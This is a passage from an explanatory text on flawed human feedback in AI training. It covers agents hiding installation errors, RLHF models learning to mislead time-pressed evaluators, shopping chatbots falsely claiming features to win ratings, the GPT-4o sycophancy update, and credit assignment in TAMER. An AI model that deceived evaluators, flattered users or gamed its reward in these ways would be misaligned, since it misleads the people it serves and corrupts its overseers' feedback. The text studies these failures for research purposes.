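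More trust doesn't solve the problem, because the trusting supervisor in the last column assumes that NumPy is there, and the agent learns to skip installing it. More suspicion doesn't reliably solve it either. In the CUDA example, it does stop the agent from hiding errors once the supervisor thinks a hidden failure is more than five times as likely as stopping. But suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, so that the agent should stop after the driver and take the 1 point for that. A supervisor who is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. Trying the installation openly averages −2.5, so the agent learns to try.

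Lang and colleagues also proved that these two failures cover every case of a certain kind. Assume that each state always produces the same observation, and compare a truly best policy that doesn't maximise G_obs with a policy that maximises G_obs but isn't truly best. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short. For any policy,

average G_obs − average G = average overestimate − average underestimate

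The second policy looks better than the first but is worse, so the left side is larger for the second policy. Its average overestimate must then be higher or its average underestimate lower.

The problem would disappear if the supervisor knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasoned perfectly from both. If the agent always hides errors, a log that contains only the driver always indicates a failure. A supervisor who knew this would value the log at −5, and hiding errors would no longer raise the agent's score. But the agent's policy changes throughout training, so the supervisor would have to keep changing how they interpret the log. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor with this much knowledge and perfect reasoning as unrealistic.

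### When the scores still determine the true return

Part of the damage comes from a false assumption built into the algorithm, that the supervisor saw the whole run. A designer who knows what the supervisor saw and believed can sometimes undo that part.

In the NumPy example, that knowledge is enough. Visible NumPy failures with and without Python installed differ in value only by what Python is worth, so comparing them gives the value of Python alone. The distrustful supervisor values the Python-only log at 0.5 points more than Python alone. The designer knows that this supervisor gives silent success a 10% chance, so a silent success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points.

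The same approach fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the instruction that discards errors. Suppose the supervisor thinks the two cases are equally likely. The value they give this log, 11, determines only the average of the two returns. The true returns are 11 and 11, but returns of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors suppressed would lead to the same feedback. More comparisons would never rule out these false returns, and an agent that maximised them would always suppress errors.

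Lang and colleagues' general rule is that a different return function fits the feedback if its difference from the true one, averaged over the supervisor's beliefs, is the same constant for every possible observation. The feedback therefore determines the true return, up to a constant, exactly when every return function that fits differs from the true one only by a constant. The only candidates are return functions that add up a reward for each state, which is why comparing visible failures was so useful in the NumPy case.

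Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the two examples with a simulated supervisor. Standard RLHF found the wrong policy in all four, and a method that took the supervisor's beliefs into account found the right one in three. One of the three successes was luck, since the feedback in that version did not determine the return. The simulated supervisor also held exactly the beliefs that the algorithm assumed. Lang and colleagues proved that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the proof applies only where the feedback would determine the return if the assumed beliefs were correct.

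### What a model of the supervisor's beliefs must contain

People don't assign probabilities to complete sequences of computer states, and nobody could write such beliefs down for a realistic task. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, high-level properties such as "the hand holds the ball". If a designer knows the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, the designer can count their approval in favour of holding the ball and give the robot no credit for blocking the camera.

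Such a model needs a list of the features that matter to the supervisor. It also has to specify how strongly each feature is really present in each run, and how strongly the supervisor believes it is present after seeing an observation. It may include limits on how the supervisor could value the features, if the designer knows of any. The values themselves are unknown, and the same values enter two sums:

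true return = Σ (actual strength of the feature) · (value of the feature)

score = Σ (strength the supervisor believes) · (value of the feature)

The designer knows the scores and the believed strengths, so they can solve the second equation for the values, then put those into the first equation to get the true return.

In one of the paper's examples, a supervisor reviews computer code and sometimes misses security vulnerabilities. Suppose working code is worth 5 points and a vulnerability −10. The supervisor sees two working programs with one vulnerability each. They spot the first vulnerability and give that program −5, but miss the other and give that program 5. Ordinary training would treat the second program as good. The belief model includes the supervisor's belief that the second program had no vulnerability, so the difference between the two scores shows that a vulnerability subtracts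 10 points. The second program's true return is therefore also −5.

If the supervisor had missed both vulnerabilities, the scores would contain no information about what vulnerabilities are worth. A return function that rewards them would fit the feedback as well as the true one. The supervisor can misjudge some cases, but the scores have to include cases where they noticed each kind of flaw. Mathematically, a false alarm would also work, because the supervisor only has to believe the flaw was there. The precise condition is that the actual features of every run can be written as a weighted sum of the features the supervisor believed were present for various observations. This condition guarantees that the scores determine the true return, in which case Lang and Forré call the model complete.

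Nobody has an exact list of the features in a supervisor's head, but a substitute belief model can work if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of scores and true returns that the supervisor's real belief model allows. Lang and Forré propose building one with a large AI model's internal activations as the features. A copy of the model would take what the supervisor saw as input and imitate the supervisor's understanding of it. The designer would fit a simple reward function that predicts the supervisor's scores from the copy's activations, then apply it to the original model's activations on the full run.

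The method is easy to try when the supervisor's only limitation is missing information. The designer fits the reward model using only what the supervisor saw, then gives it the full run when it scores the agent. If the supervisor also misunderstands what is in plain view, the copy has to reproduce that misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest telling the copy to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model that imitates a person's answers may not imitate the person's beliefs internally.

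They had not tested any of this, and the proposal depends heavily on the large model. Its activations have to show correctly whether the code has a vulnerability or the picture is a copy, which are the facts the supervisor was missing. The supervisor would then only have to supply the values, which is much easier. But somebody still has to establish that the activations represent the facts correctly.

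### Three minutes to judge an answer

People can also miss things in front of them because they run out of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people who are short of time without making it better at the task.

In one task, a language model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators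 judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained to predict how people judged answers when they had no time limit. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

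| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three rows, while the models' correctness barely improved. Random guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

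Less effort by the evaluators doesn't seem to explain the change. On the questions, they used the full three minutes before and after. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, although the statistical evidence for programming is weak (p = 0.049, with only ten people). When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models did improve and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

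The outputs show how the evaluators went wrong. Before RLHF, the model often argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which exposed its errors. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

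These results come from small, old models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages. The programming result is also less direct than the others because no person supplied the training reward, although the reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63). Wen and colleagues did not vary the skill of their evaluators, and they asked only whether an output was correct. Lang and Forré cite the study as a reason to model what evaluators believe, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't retest it.

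Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and so doesn't rely on the model's own explanations. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions, and a probe had detected the flawed programs with a score of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. On the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after tuning. Wen and colleagues conclude that a method that works on deliberately planted deception may not work on the kind that training produces by accident.

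## Scoring an action before its consequences are known

A supervisor who sees everything an agent does and has plenty of time to check it still can't see results that haven't happened yet. People usually rate a chatbot's advice when the conversation ends, before they have acted on it. Their rating is partly a forecast, because the value of the advice depends on what happens to someone who follows it. The agent's words shape that forecast, so the agent can raise its score by making the person more optimistic.

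Suppose a shopper will only accept a television with 8K resolution. The shop has one candidate, whose listing doesn't give the resolution, and one in five such televisions has 8K. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving empty-handed 0. If the chatbot admits that the listing gives no resolution, the shopper leaves. If it claims that the television has 8K, the shopper buys it, and the purchase is worth on average

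0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · (−1) = −0.6

A shopper who is 90% sure that the chatbot is right expects a value of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8. If the rating reflects that expectation, the false claim scores 0.8 and the honest answer scores 0. A more convincing claim about the same television that left the shopper 99% sure would score 0.98.

The score the shopper gives on the spot is the true value plus the shopper's error, here −0.6 + 1.4. Training rewards an increase in either part. The chatbot can't improve the televisions in stock, but it can increase the error by changing a few words.

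### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the two kinds of score with a pair of definitions. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know. EU(s) is the return the user can expect from then on, given what they will decide to do. After the conversation, the user gives each possible state a probability b(s), and a simulator gives it a probability w(s). Then, summing over all possible states,

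foresight value = Σ b(s) · EU(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · EU(s)

The only difference is whose probabilities go into the sum. The agent can influence the user's probabilities, because they come partly from the conversation. A designer can keep the conversation from affecting the simulator's probabilities by leaving it out of the simulator's input. The conversation still affects the hindsight value through EU(s), since it influences what the user decides to buy. The hindsight value should reflect this influence, because talking someone into buying the wrong television is a real effect of the agent's behaviour.

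The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a simulation before the scoring. After the agent talks to a user and the user makes a decision, the simulator generates what happens next. The supervisor then gives a score based on both the conversation and the simulated outcome. The rest of the training works like ordinary RLHF. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes because it would be impractical, and sometimes unethical, to let real people suffer the results of bad advice to get better feedback.

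### Simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each customer chose between three products, which differed in price and eight other features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot had the full descriptions, but the customer had to ask for them. Every customer required one particular feature, and some also wanted the lowest price.

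The researchers defined true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had the feature, true utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Paying $1,860 when a suitable television was available for $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, acted as the supervisor in place of a person and gave all the training feedback. It also played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It talked to the chatbots of two stores and chose the store whose service it preferred. For each of the three tasks, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

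They also compared two training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the chatbot against a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, using answers the chatbot writes as it learns. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to fit a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model. The results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task are below, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

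| Algorithm | When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | after seeing the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | after seeing the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the feature they required. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight correctly told the customer that none of the three televisions had it.

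PPO with immediate feedback did more damage than DPO, probably because a chatbot that keeps writing new answers has more chances to find wording that the reward model overrates. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with both algorithms, and also on the restaurant and course tasks, where immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility.

The customers in the table's hindsight rows learned only about the product they had bought, so the chatbot could leave out better options without their finding out. In one case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but never learned about the cheaper one. By the researchers' measure, the purchase was worth 0.81 when 1 was available. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the simulated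 customers full information about all the options, and satisfaction then matched true utility.

### Two hundred people rate the finished chatbots

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 participants recruited online. They randomly assigned half to each version. Participants asked the chatbot about a required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the product.

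| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, so anyone using those ratings to choose between them would have had no reason to avoid the one that misled its customers. Liang and colleagues found a significant correlation between a person's first rating and the true utility of their decision for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the misleading one.

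These are large differences, but the task made hindsight easy. Participants learned the outcome, a single fact, within minutes, and they had not spent their own money. The chatbot's replies were written in advance, so participants could not press it for evidence. The television's resolution was already fixed when the customer gave the first rating, so a fact-checker with the product description could have caught the lie without simulating anything. Advice on a business plan would be a harder test, because no one can look up whether the plan will work.

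The study also leaves open whether people would have trained the chatbots the way the language model did. To check this, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The majority preferred the same store as the language model in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for simple shopping decisions, but ten scenarios are few, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

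### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

In the television example, the true chance of 8K resolution is 20%. Suppose the simulator estimates it at 40%. The purchase then scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is too high but still below the 0 for leaving, so training still favours the honest answer. A more persuasive chatbot doesn't get a higher score, because its words don't change the simulator's estimate. But with immediate feedback, the error grows as the chatbot becomes more persuasive.

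Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

They conclude that the agent has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. But the agent can still exploit existing errors in them. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 60%, the purchase would be worth 0.2 and training would favour the false claim. Likewise, if the simulator overrated one brand, the chatbot would learn to recommend it. The supervisor also still reads the conversation, so charming or confident wording may affect the score even when the supervisor can see the predicted outcome.

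The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose the supervisor sees N steps of consequences and ignores everything later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Liang and colleagues show that the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

For N = 50, this is about 0.05 out of a maximum return of 10 when γ = 0.9, and about 60 out of a maximum of 100 when γ = 0.99. So fifty steps of hindsight are enough for an agent that gives most weight to near-term rewards, but they guarantee little when most of the consequences come later. The bound also assumes that the supervisor sees the true consequences and values them correctly.

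### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trouble with immediate feedback on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

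OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

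OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

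The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would do well on the first measure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

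In the second post, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

The episode fits the argument about foresight, but it is weaker evidence than the shopping experiments. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Some users may also have just enjoyed the flattery, without forecasting anything. Measuring long-term satisfaction is only a partial remedy, because someone who never finds out that the advice was bad may stay satisfied with it.

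### People who overlook delays

Supervisors can also forecast badly without the agent influencing them. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal article 1989), Sterman studied how people manage a system that responds slowly. Participants played the Beer Distribution Game, in which four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer down the chain and order more from the next business up, but orders take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The public buys four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5 onwards.

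Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including MIT students and business executives. Their costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. The factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although the public never bought more than eight.

The same simple rule, with different settings, described most players' decisions well:

order = expected sales + α · (target − stock − β · beer on order)

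Here α is the share of the shortfall that a player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the outstanding orders that the player takes into account. The best value of β was 1, but the players averaged 0.34, so in effect they ignored about two-thirds of the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

Suppose a player is 15 cases short, tries to make up the whole shortfall each week, and has to wait three weeks for the first delivery. Leaving aside regular sales, a player with β = 1 orders 15 cases once, while a player with β = 0 orders 15 cases three times, for a total of 45. With β = 0.34, the orders are 15, 9.9 and 6.5, for a total of about 31, which is about twice what the player needs. Players typically ran short, ordered too much, and later had to pay to store the surplus.

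Afterwards, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought the public had been buying. Most drew a steep rise followed by a fall, and most blamed their poor results on erratic customers. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings.

The players' inability to see one another's plans might explain some of their errors, but Sterman also reports similar errors in an earlier experiment without that limitation. In it, one person made investment decisions for a simulated economy, with perfect information and no time limit. Those participants also underestimated delays, and they overlooked earlier decisions that had yet to take effect.

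A supervisor who thinks like these players would approve each new order while stock was low, much like the occupant who presses minus because the room is still cold. This is an extrapolation, since Sterman's players ran a business themselves rather than scoring an agent. If it holds, a simulator that tracked outstanding orders would help by showing the coming surplus before the supervisor gave a score. Waiting for the results might not help, because the players watched theirs for about 36 weeks and still blamed the wrong cause.

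### Blaming a sound decision for bad luck

People who know how a decision turned out also tend to judge it by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man had heart pain that had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician chose the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

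The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet their ratings still showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

A later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so that participants could not suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than they did. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200, a choice they rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

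Hindsight scoring could penalize an agent for good advice. A medical chatbot that recommended a heart operation for sound reasons would get a bad score if the patient died. Foresight scores avoid this problem because the supervisor gives them before knowing the result.

Baron and Hershey do accept that outcomes can be relevant. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Results also help people estimate how likely similar results are in future, just as drawing cards from a deck helps someone learn what is in it. Both reasons apply to many AI agents, which may have information their supervisors lack and make similar decisions thousands of times. The bias appears when people already know the odds and still let the result change their view of the decision.

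### When averaging over outcomes is enough

Bad luck does little harm if the supervisor scores the outcome rather than the decision, and training averages over many outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot's floor has dried, so the robot slips on only 2% of trips by the short route. Each successful trip scores 8 and each broken box −12, so the short route is worth 7.6 on average, against 6 for the long one. After one broken box the short route looks much worse than the long one, but over many trips its average score settles at 7.6, and the agent learns to take it. The average is typically off by 2.8 points after one trip but by only 0.28 after a hundred, which is much less than the 1.6-point difference between the routes.

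Averaging doesn't help if the supervisor overreacts to bad results. A supervisor who is angry about the broken box might count it as −100 instead of −10. The cost of the trip brings the score to −102, and the average for the short route falls to 5.8, below the long route's 6.

Such a distortion is hard to identify, as Baron and Hershey's gambles show. Weighted by the odds, the ratings average 4.7 for choosing the gamble and 10.5 for taking the $200, although the gamble pays $240 on average. Participants may have overreacted to losses, or they may have thought a certain $200 was the wiser choice, as many people would, and the averages are consistent with both explanations.

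Comparisons cause a different problem, because they record which outcome was better but not by how much. On the wet floor, where the robot slips on 30% of short-route trips, the long route is better on average. But if a supervisor compares one trip on each route, the short route wins 70% of the time, by 8 to 6. A reward model whose only input is the route will therefore learn to score the short route higher. The result is similar if the supervisor's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the short route 62% of the wins.

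The supervisor could instead compare ten trips on each route at once. A typical set for the short route would have seven deliveries and three broken boxes, for a total of 20, so the long route would clearly win with 60. RLHS also collects comparisons after single outcomes, so it could have the same problem in tasks where luck matters. Luck played little part in the shopping experiments, because a product either had the required feature or did not.

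Estimating the risk of rare disasters requires many more samples. If one recommendation in a thousand causes a loss of 10,000, the average loss is 10 per recommendation. But a hundred sampled outcomes have about a 90% chance of including no such loss, which would make the recommendation look safe.

Extra samples also can't correct a simulator that uses the wrong probabilities. If it models a wet floor as dry, a million simulated deliveries will give a more precise estimate of the short route's value, but the estimate will still be wrong.

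## Working out which action deserves the score

Waiting for the outcome gives a supervisor better evidence, but the agent has usually taken many more actions by then, and the score has to be matched to the right one. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Part of the delay is the supervisor's reaction time. A person watching a simulated car needs a fraction of a second to notice a bad turn and press a key, while the car keeps moving. This reaction time varies little, so software can allow for it. The rest of the delay comes from the environment. Depending on the task, an action may take seconds or months to have its effect, and the supervisor may not know how long.

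### Sharing out one key press

TAMER deals with the reaction delay. Knox and Stone tested it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) with trainers who watched an agent on a screen and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could easily score each placement. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast to score single actions.

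For fast tasks like this, TAMER works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the software keeps a record of its recent states and actions.
2. When the trainer presses a key, the software estimates the probability that the trainer was reacting to each recent action. These probabilities are the actions' credits, and they add up to 1.
3. The reward model adds up its predictions for those actions, weighted by their credits, and adjusts so that the total comes closer to the trainer's score.
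4. In the next state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score.

If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

How much credit each step gets depends on an assumed distribution of reaction times. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If steps last 150 milliseconds and a trainer presses plus just as one ends, that step is too recent to get any credit, and the three before it get 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, starting with the most recent. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) recommends a hump-shaped curve that resembles people's reaction times in visual search tasks, and suggests fitting it to each trainer with a short reaction test.

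### Praise that lands on the wrong action

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a full cup, grips it, and jerks it upwards. The trainer presses plus, and the software gives a credit of 0.6 to the jerk, 0.3 to the grip and 0.1 to the reach. For simplicity, let the model store a separate prediction for each action, starting at 0. Its prediction for this key press is

0.6 · jerk + 0.3 · grip + 0.1 · reach = 0

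The score was +1, so the error is 1. Each prediction then changes by the product of the error, the action's credit and a step size of 0.5. The new predictions are 0.3 for the jerk, 0.15 for the grip and 0.05 for the reach.

If the trainer was praising the grip, the jerk has received twice as much credit as the action they liked. The next time the arm holds the cup, it will jerk it upwards, because the model predicts 0.3 for the jerk and 0 for a gentle lift. Suppose the trainer now presses minus for the jerk, and the credits are the same as before. The model predicted a score of 0.23 and got −1, so the error is −1.23. The predictions fall to −0.07 for the jerk, −0.03 for the grip and −0.01 for the reach. The jerk now ranks below a gentle lift, as it should, but the grip has also fallen below 0, so the arm will try a different grip next time, although the trainer liked this one. More scores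 will usually correct this, as long as the same grip and the same jerk don't always occur together.

The error is larger if the trainer thought for a moment and was actually praising the reach, because nine-tenths of the credit then goes to later actions. If the trainer presses plus early because they expect a good grip, the grip gets no credit, since it hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues describe an agent walking towards a cliff while its trainer keeps sending negative signals. The trainer is objecting to where the agent is heading, but TAMER applies the signals only to steps the agent has already taken. The researchers would like agents to learn from feedback on both past and future actions, but they see no obvious way to divide the credit between the two.

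Knox and Stone's formula assumes that people aim each score at a single action, but they accept that this isn't always true. They expect little harm from this because the formula spreads the credit over several actions. Their Mountain Car results suggest that the method is at least good enough for a simple task. Agents with 19 different trainers learned faster on average than agents that used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, although the advantage over the better-tuned version of that algorithm disappeared after about five attempts. The experiment did not include a TAMER agent that ignored the reaction delay, so it doesn't show how much the credit formula contributed.

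### Fifteen minutes of bowling

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents that see only the pixels on a screen. It replaced TAMER's simple reward model with a neural network. Before any human training, part of the network learned from random play to compress two game images into 100 numbers. People gave a new score only about every 25 steps, so the software stored every score and learned from the stored scores every ten steps.

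They also changed the way the model learns from a shared score. In TAMER, only the weighted total has to match the score. If the trainer kept pressing plus for the same reach, grip and jerk, the predictions would settle at about 0.22, 0.65 and 1.30. Deep TAMER moves each prediction towards the full score, and the credit determines only how strongly. For the cup, it minimises

0.6 · (jerk − 1)² + 0.3 · (grip − 1)² + 0.1 · (reach − 1)²

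so all three predictions would eventually reach 1. When scores conflict, a prediction settles at their weighted average. An action with a credit of 0.1 from a +1 and 0.6 from a −1 ends up at (0.1 − 0.6) / 0.7, or −0.71.

Warnell and colleagues had nine people train agents to play the Atari game Bowling by scoring their behaviour. They assumed that each score referred to something the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. At 20 steps per second, each score therefore applied equally to about 76 actions. This method is crude, but each action usually fell within the windows of about three scores, and bad actions should attract lower scores on average.

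After 15 minutes of training, the average Deep TAMER agent outscored a professional game tester. It had passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and six of the nine agents beat the person who trained them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and two standard deep-learning algorithms also failed in the same time. The 15 minutes don't include each trainer's ten-minute practice session or the earlier learning from random play. Deep TAMER differs from TAMER in several ways, so we can't tell how much the new way of sharing credit helped. Warnell and colleagues think the original failed because its reward model was too simple for images.

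### When the effect is slow

Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes most of the credit-assignment problem, because the trainer considers an action's long-term effects and scores it straight away. But this depends on the trainer being able to foresee those effects. A trainer who can't has to wait for the result and work out what caused it, which people find difficult even when the delay is a few seconds.

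Shanks and Pearson (1987), in *A Production System Model of Causality Judgement*, asked 16 students to judge how strongly pressing the space bar caused a triangle to flash on a screen. Each press had a 75% chance of producing a flash, and the triangle never flashed otherwise. The flash came immediately or after 4, 8 or 16 seconds, and the students could keep pressing while they waited. After two minutes, they rated the key from 0 (no effect) to 100 (always worked). For comparison, they then rated a key that had no effect while the computer replayed the same pattern of flashes.

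| Delay before the flash | Rating of the working key | Rating of the dead key |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 21 |
| 4 seconds | 34 | 20 |
| 8 seconds | 35 | 27 |
| 16 seconds | 22 | 19 |

The working key was equally effective at every delay, but at 8 and 16 seconds its ratings did not differ reliably from the dead key's. Shanks and Pearson count the difference at 4 seconds as significant, though only a one-sided test supports this (t = 1.90). Using the same kind of task, Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989) found that people could no longer tell a working key from a dead one once the delay exceeded two seconds.

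Delay also makes it harder to tell a good action from a mediocre one. In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, participants rated causes that produced an effect 75% or 50% of the time. Their ratings of the two differed more when the effect was immediate than when it came two or five seconds later.

A signal during the wait can help. Shanks (1989) found in *Selectional processes in causality judgment* that a stimulus between the action and the outcome could remove the effect of the delay. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, a signal improved people's judgements when the delay was six seconds but made no difference when it was two. The occupant with the slow radiators might benefit from a light that comes on when hot water starts to flow.

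Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, argued that the effect of a delay on causal judgements depends on how long people expect the cause to take, so delay doesn't always weaken these judgements in the same way. For example, people don't decide after ten seconds that a headache tablet has failed, because they expect it to take longer. On this view, an effect that comes too soon should also make people doubt the cause.

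An experiment by Mendelson and Shultz (1976) shows that a belief about the mechanism can determine which event people take to be the cause. Children aged four to seven watched someone drop marbles into two holes in a box. Whenever a marble went into hole A, a bell rang five seconds later. If a marble went into hole B five seconds after one went into A, the bell rang immediately afterwards, but a marble in B alone was not followed by a ring. The children mostly chose A as the cause when a rubber tube seemed to connect the box to the bell, and mostly chose B when there was no tube.

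These experiments used simple devices and delays of seconds. A supervisor who can reread a transcript doesn't have to remember key presses, but may have to trace an effect back through hundreds of actions. The bell experiment suggests that supervisors will do this better if they know how the environment works, which direct supervision already assumes they do.

### Marking the result or marking every step

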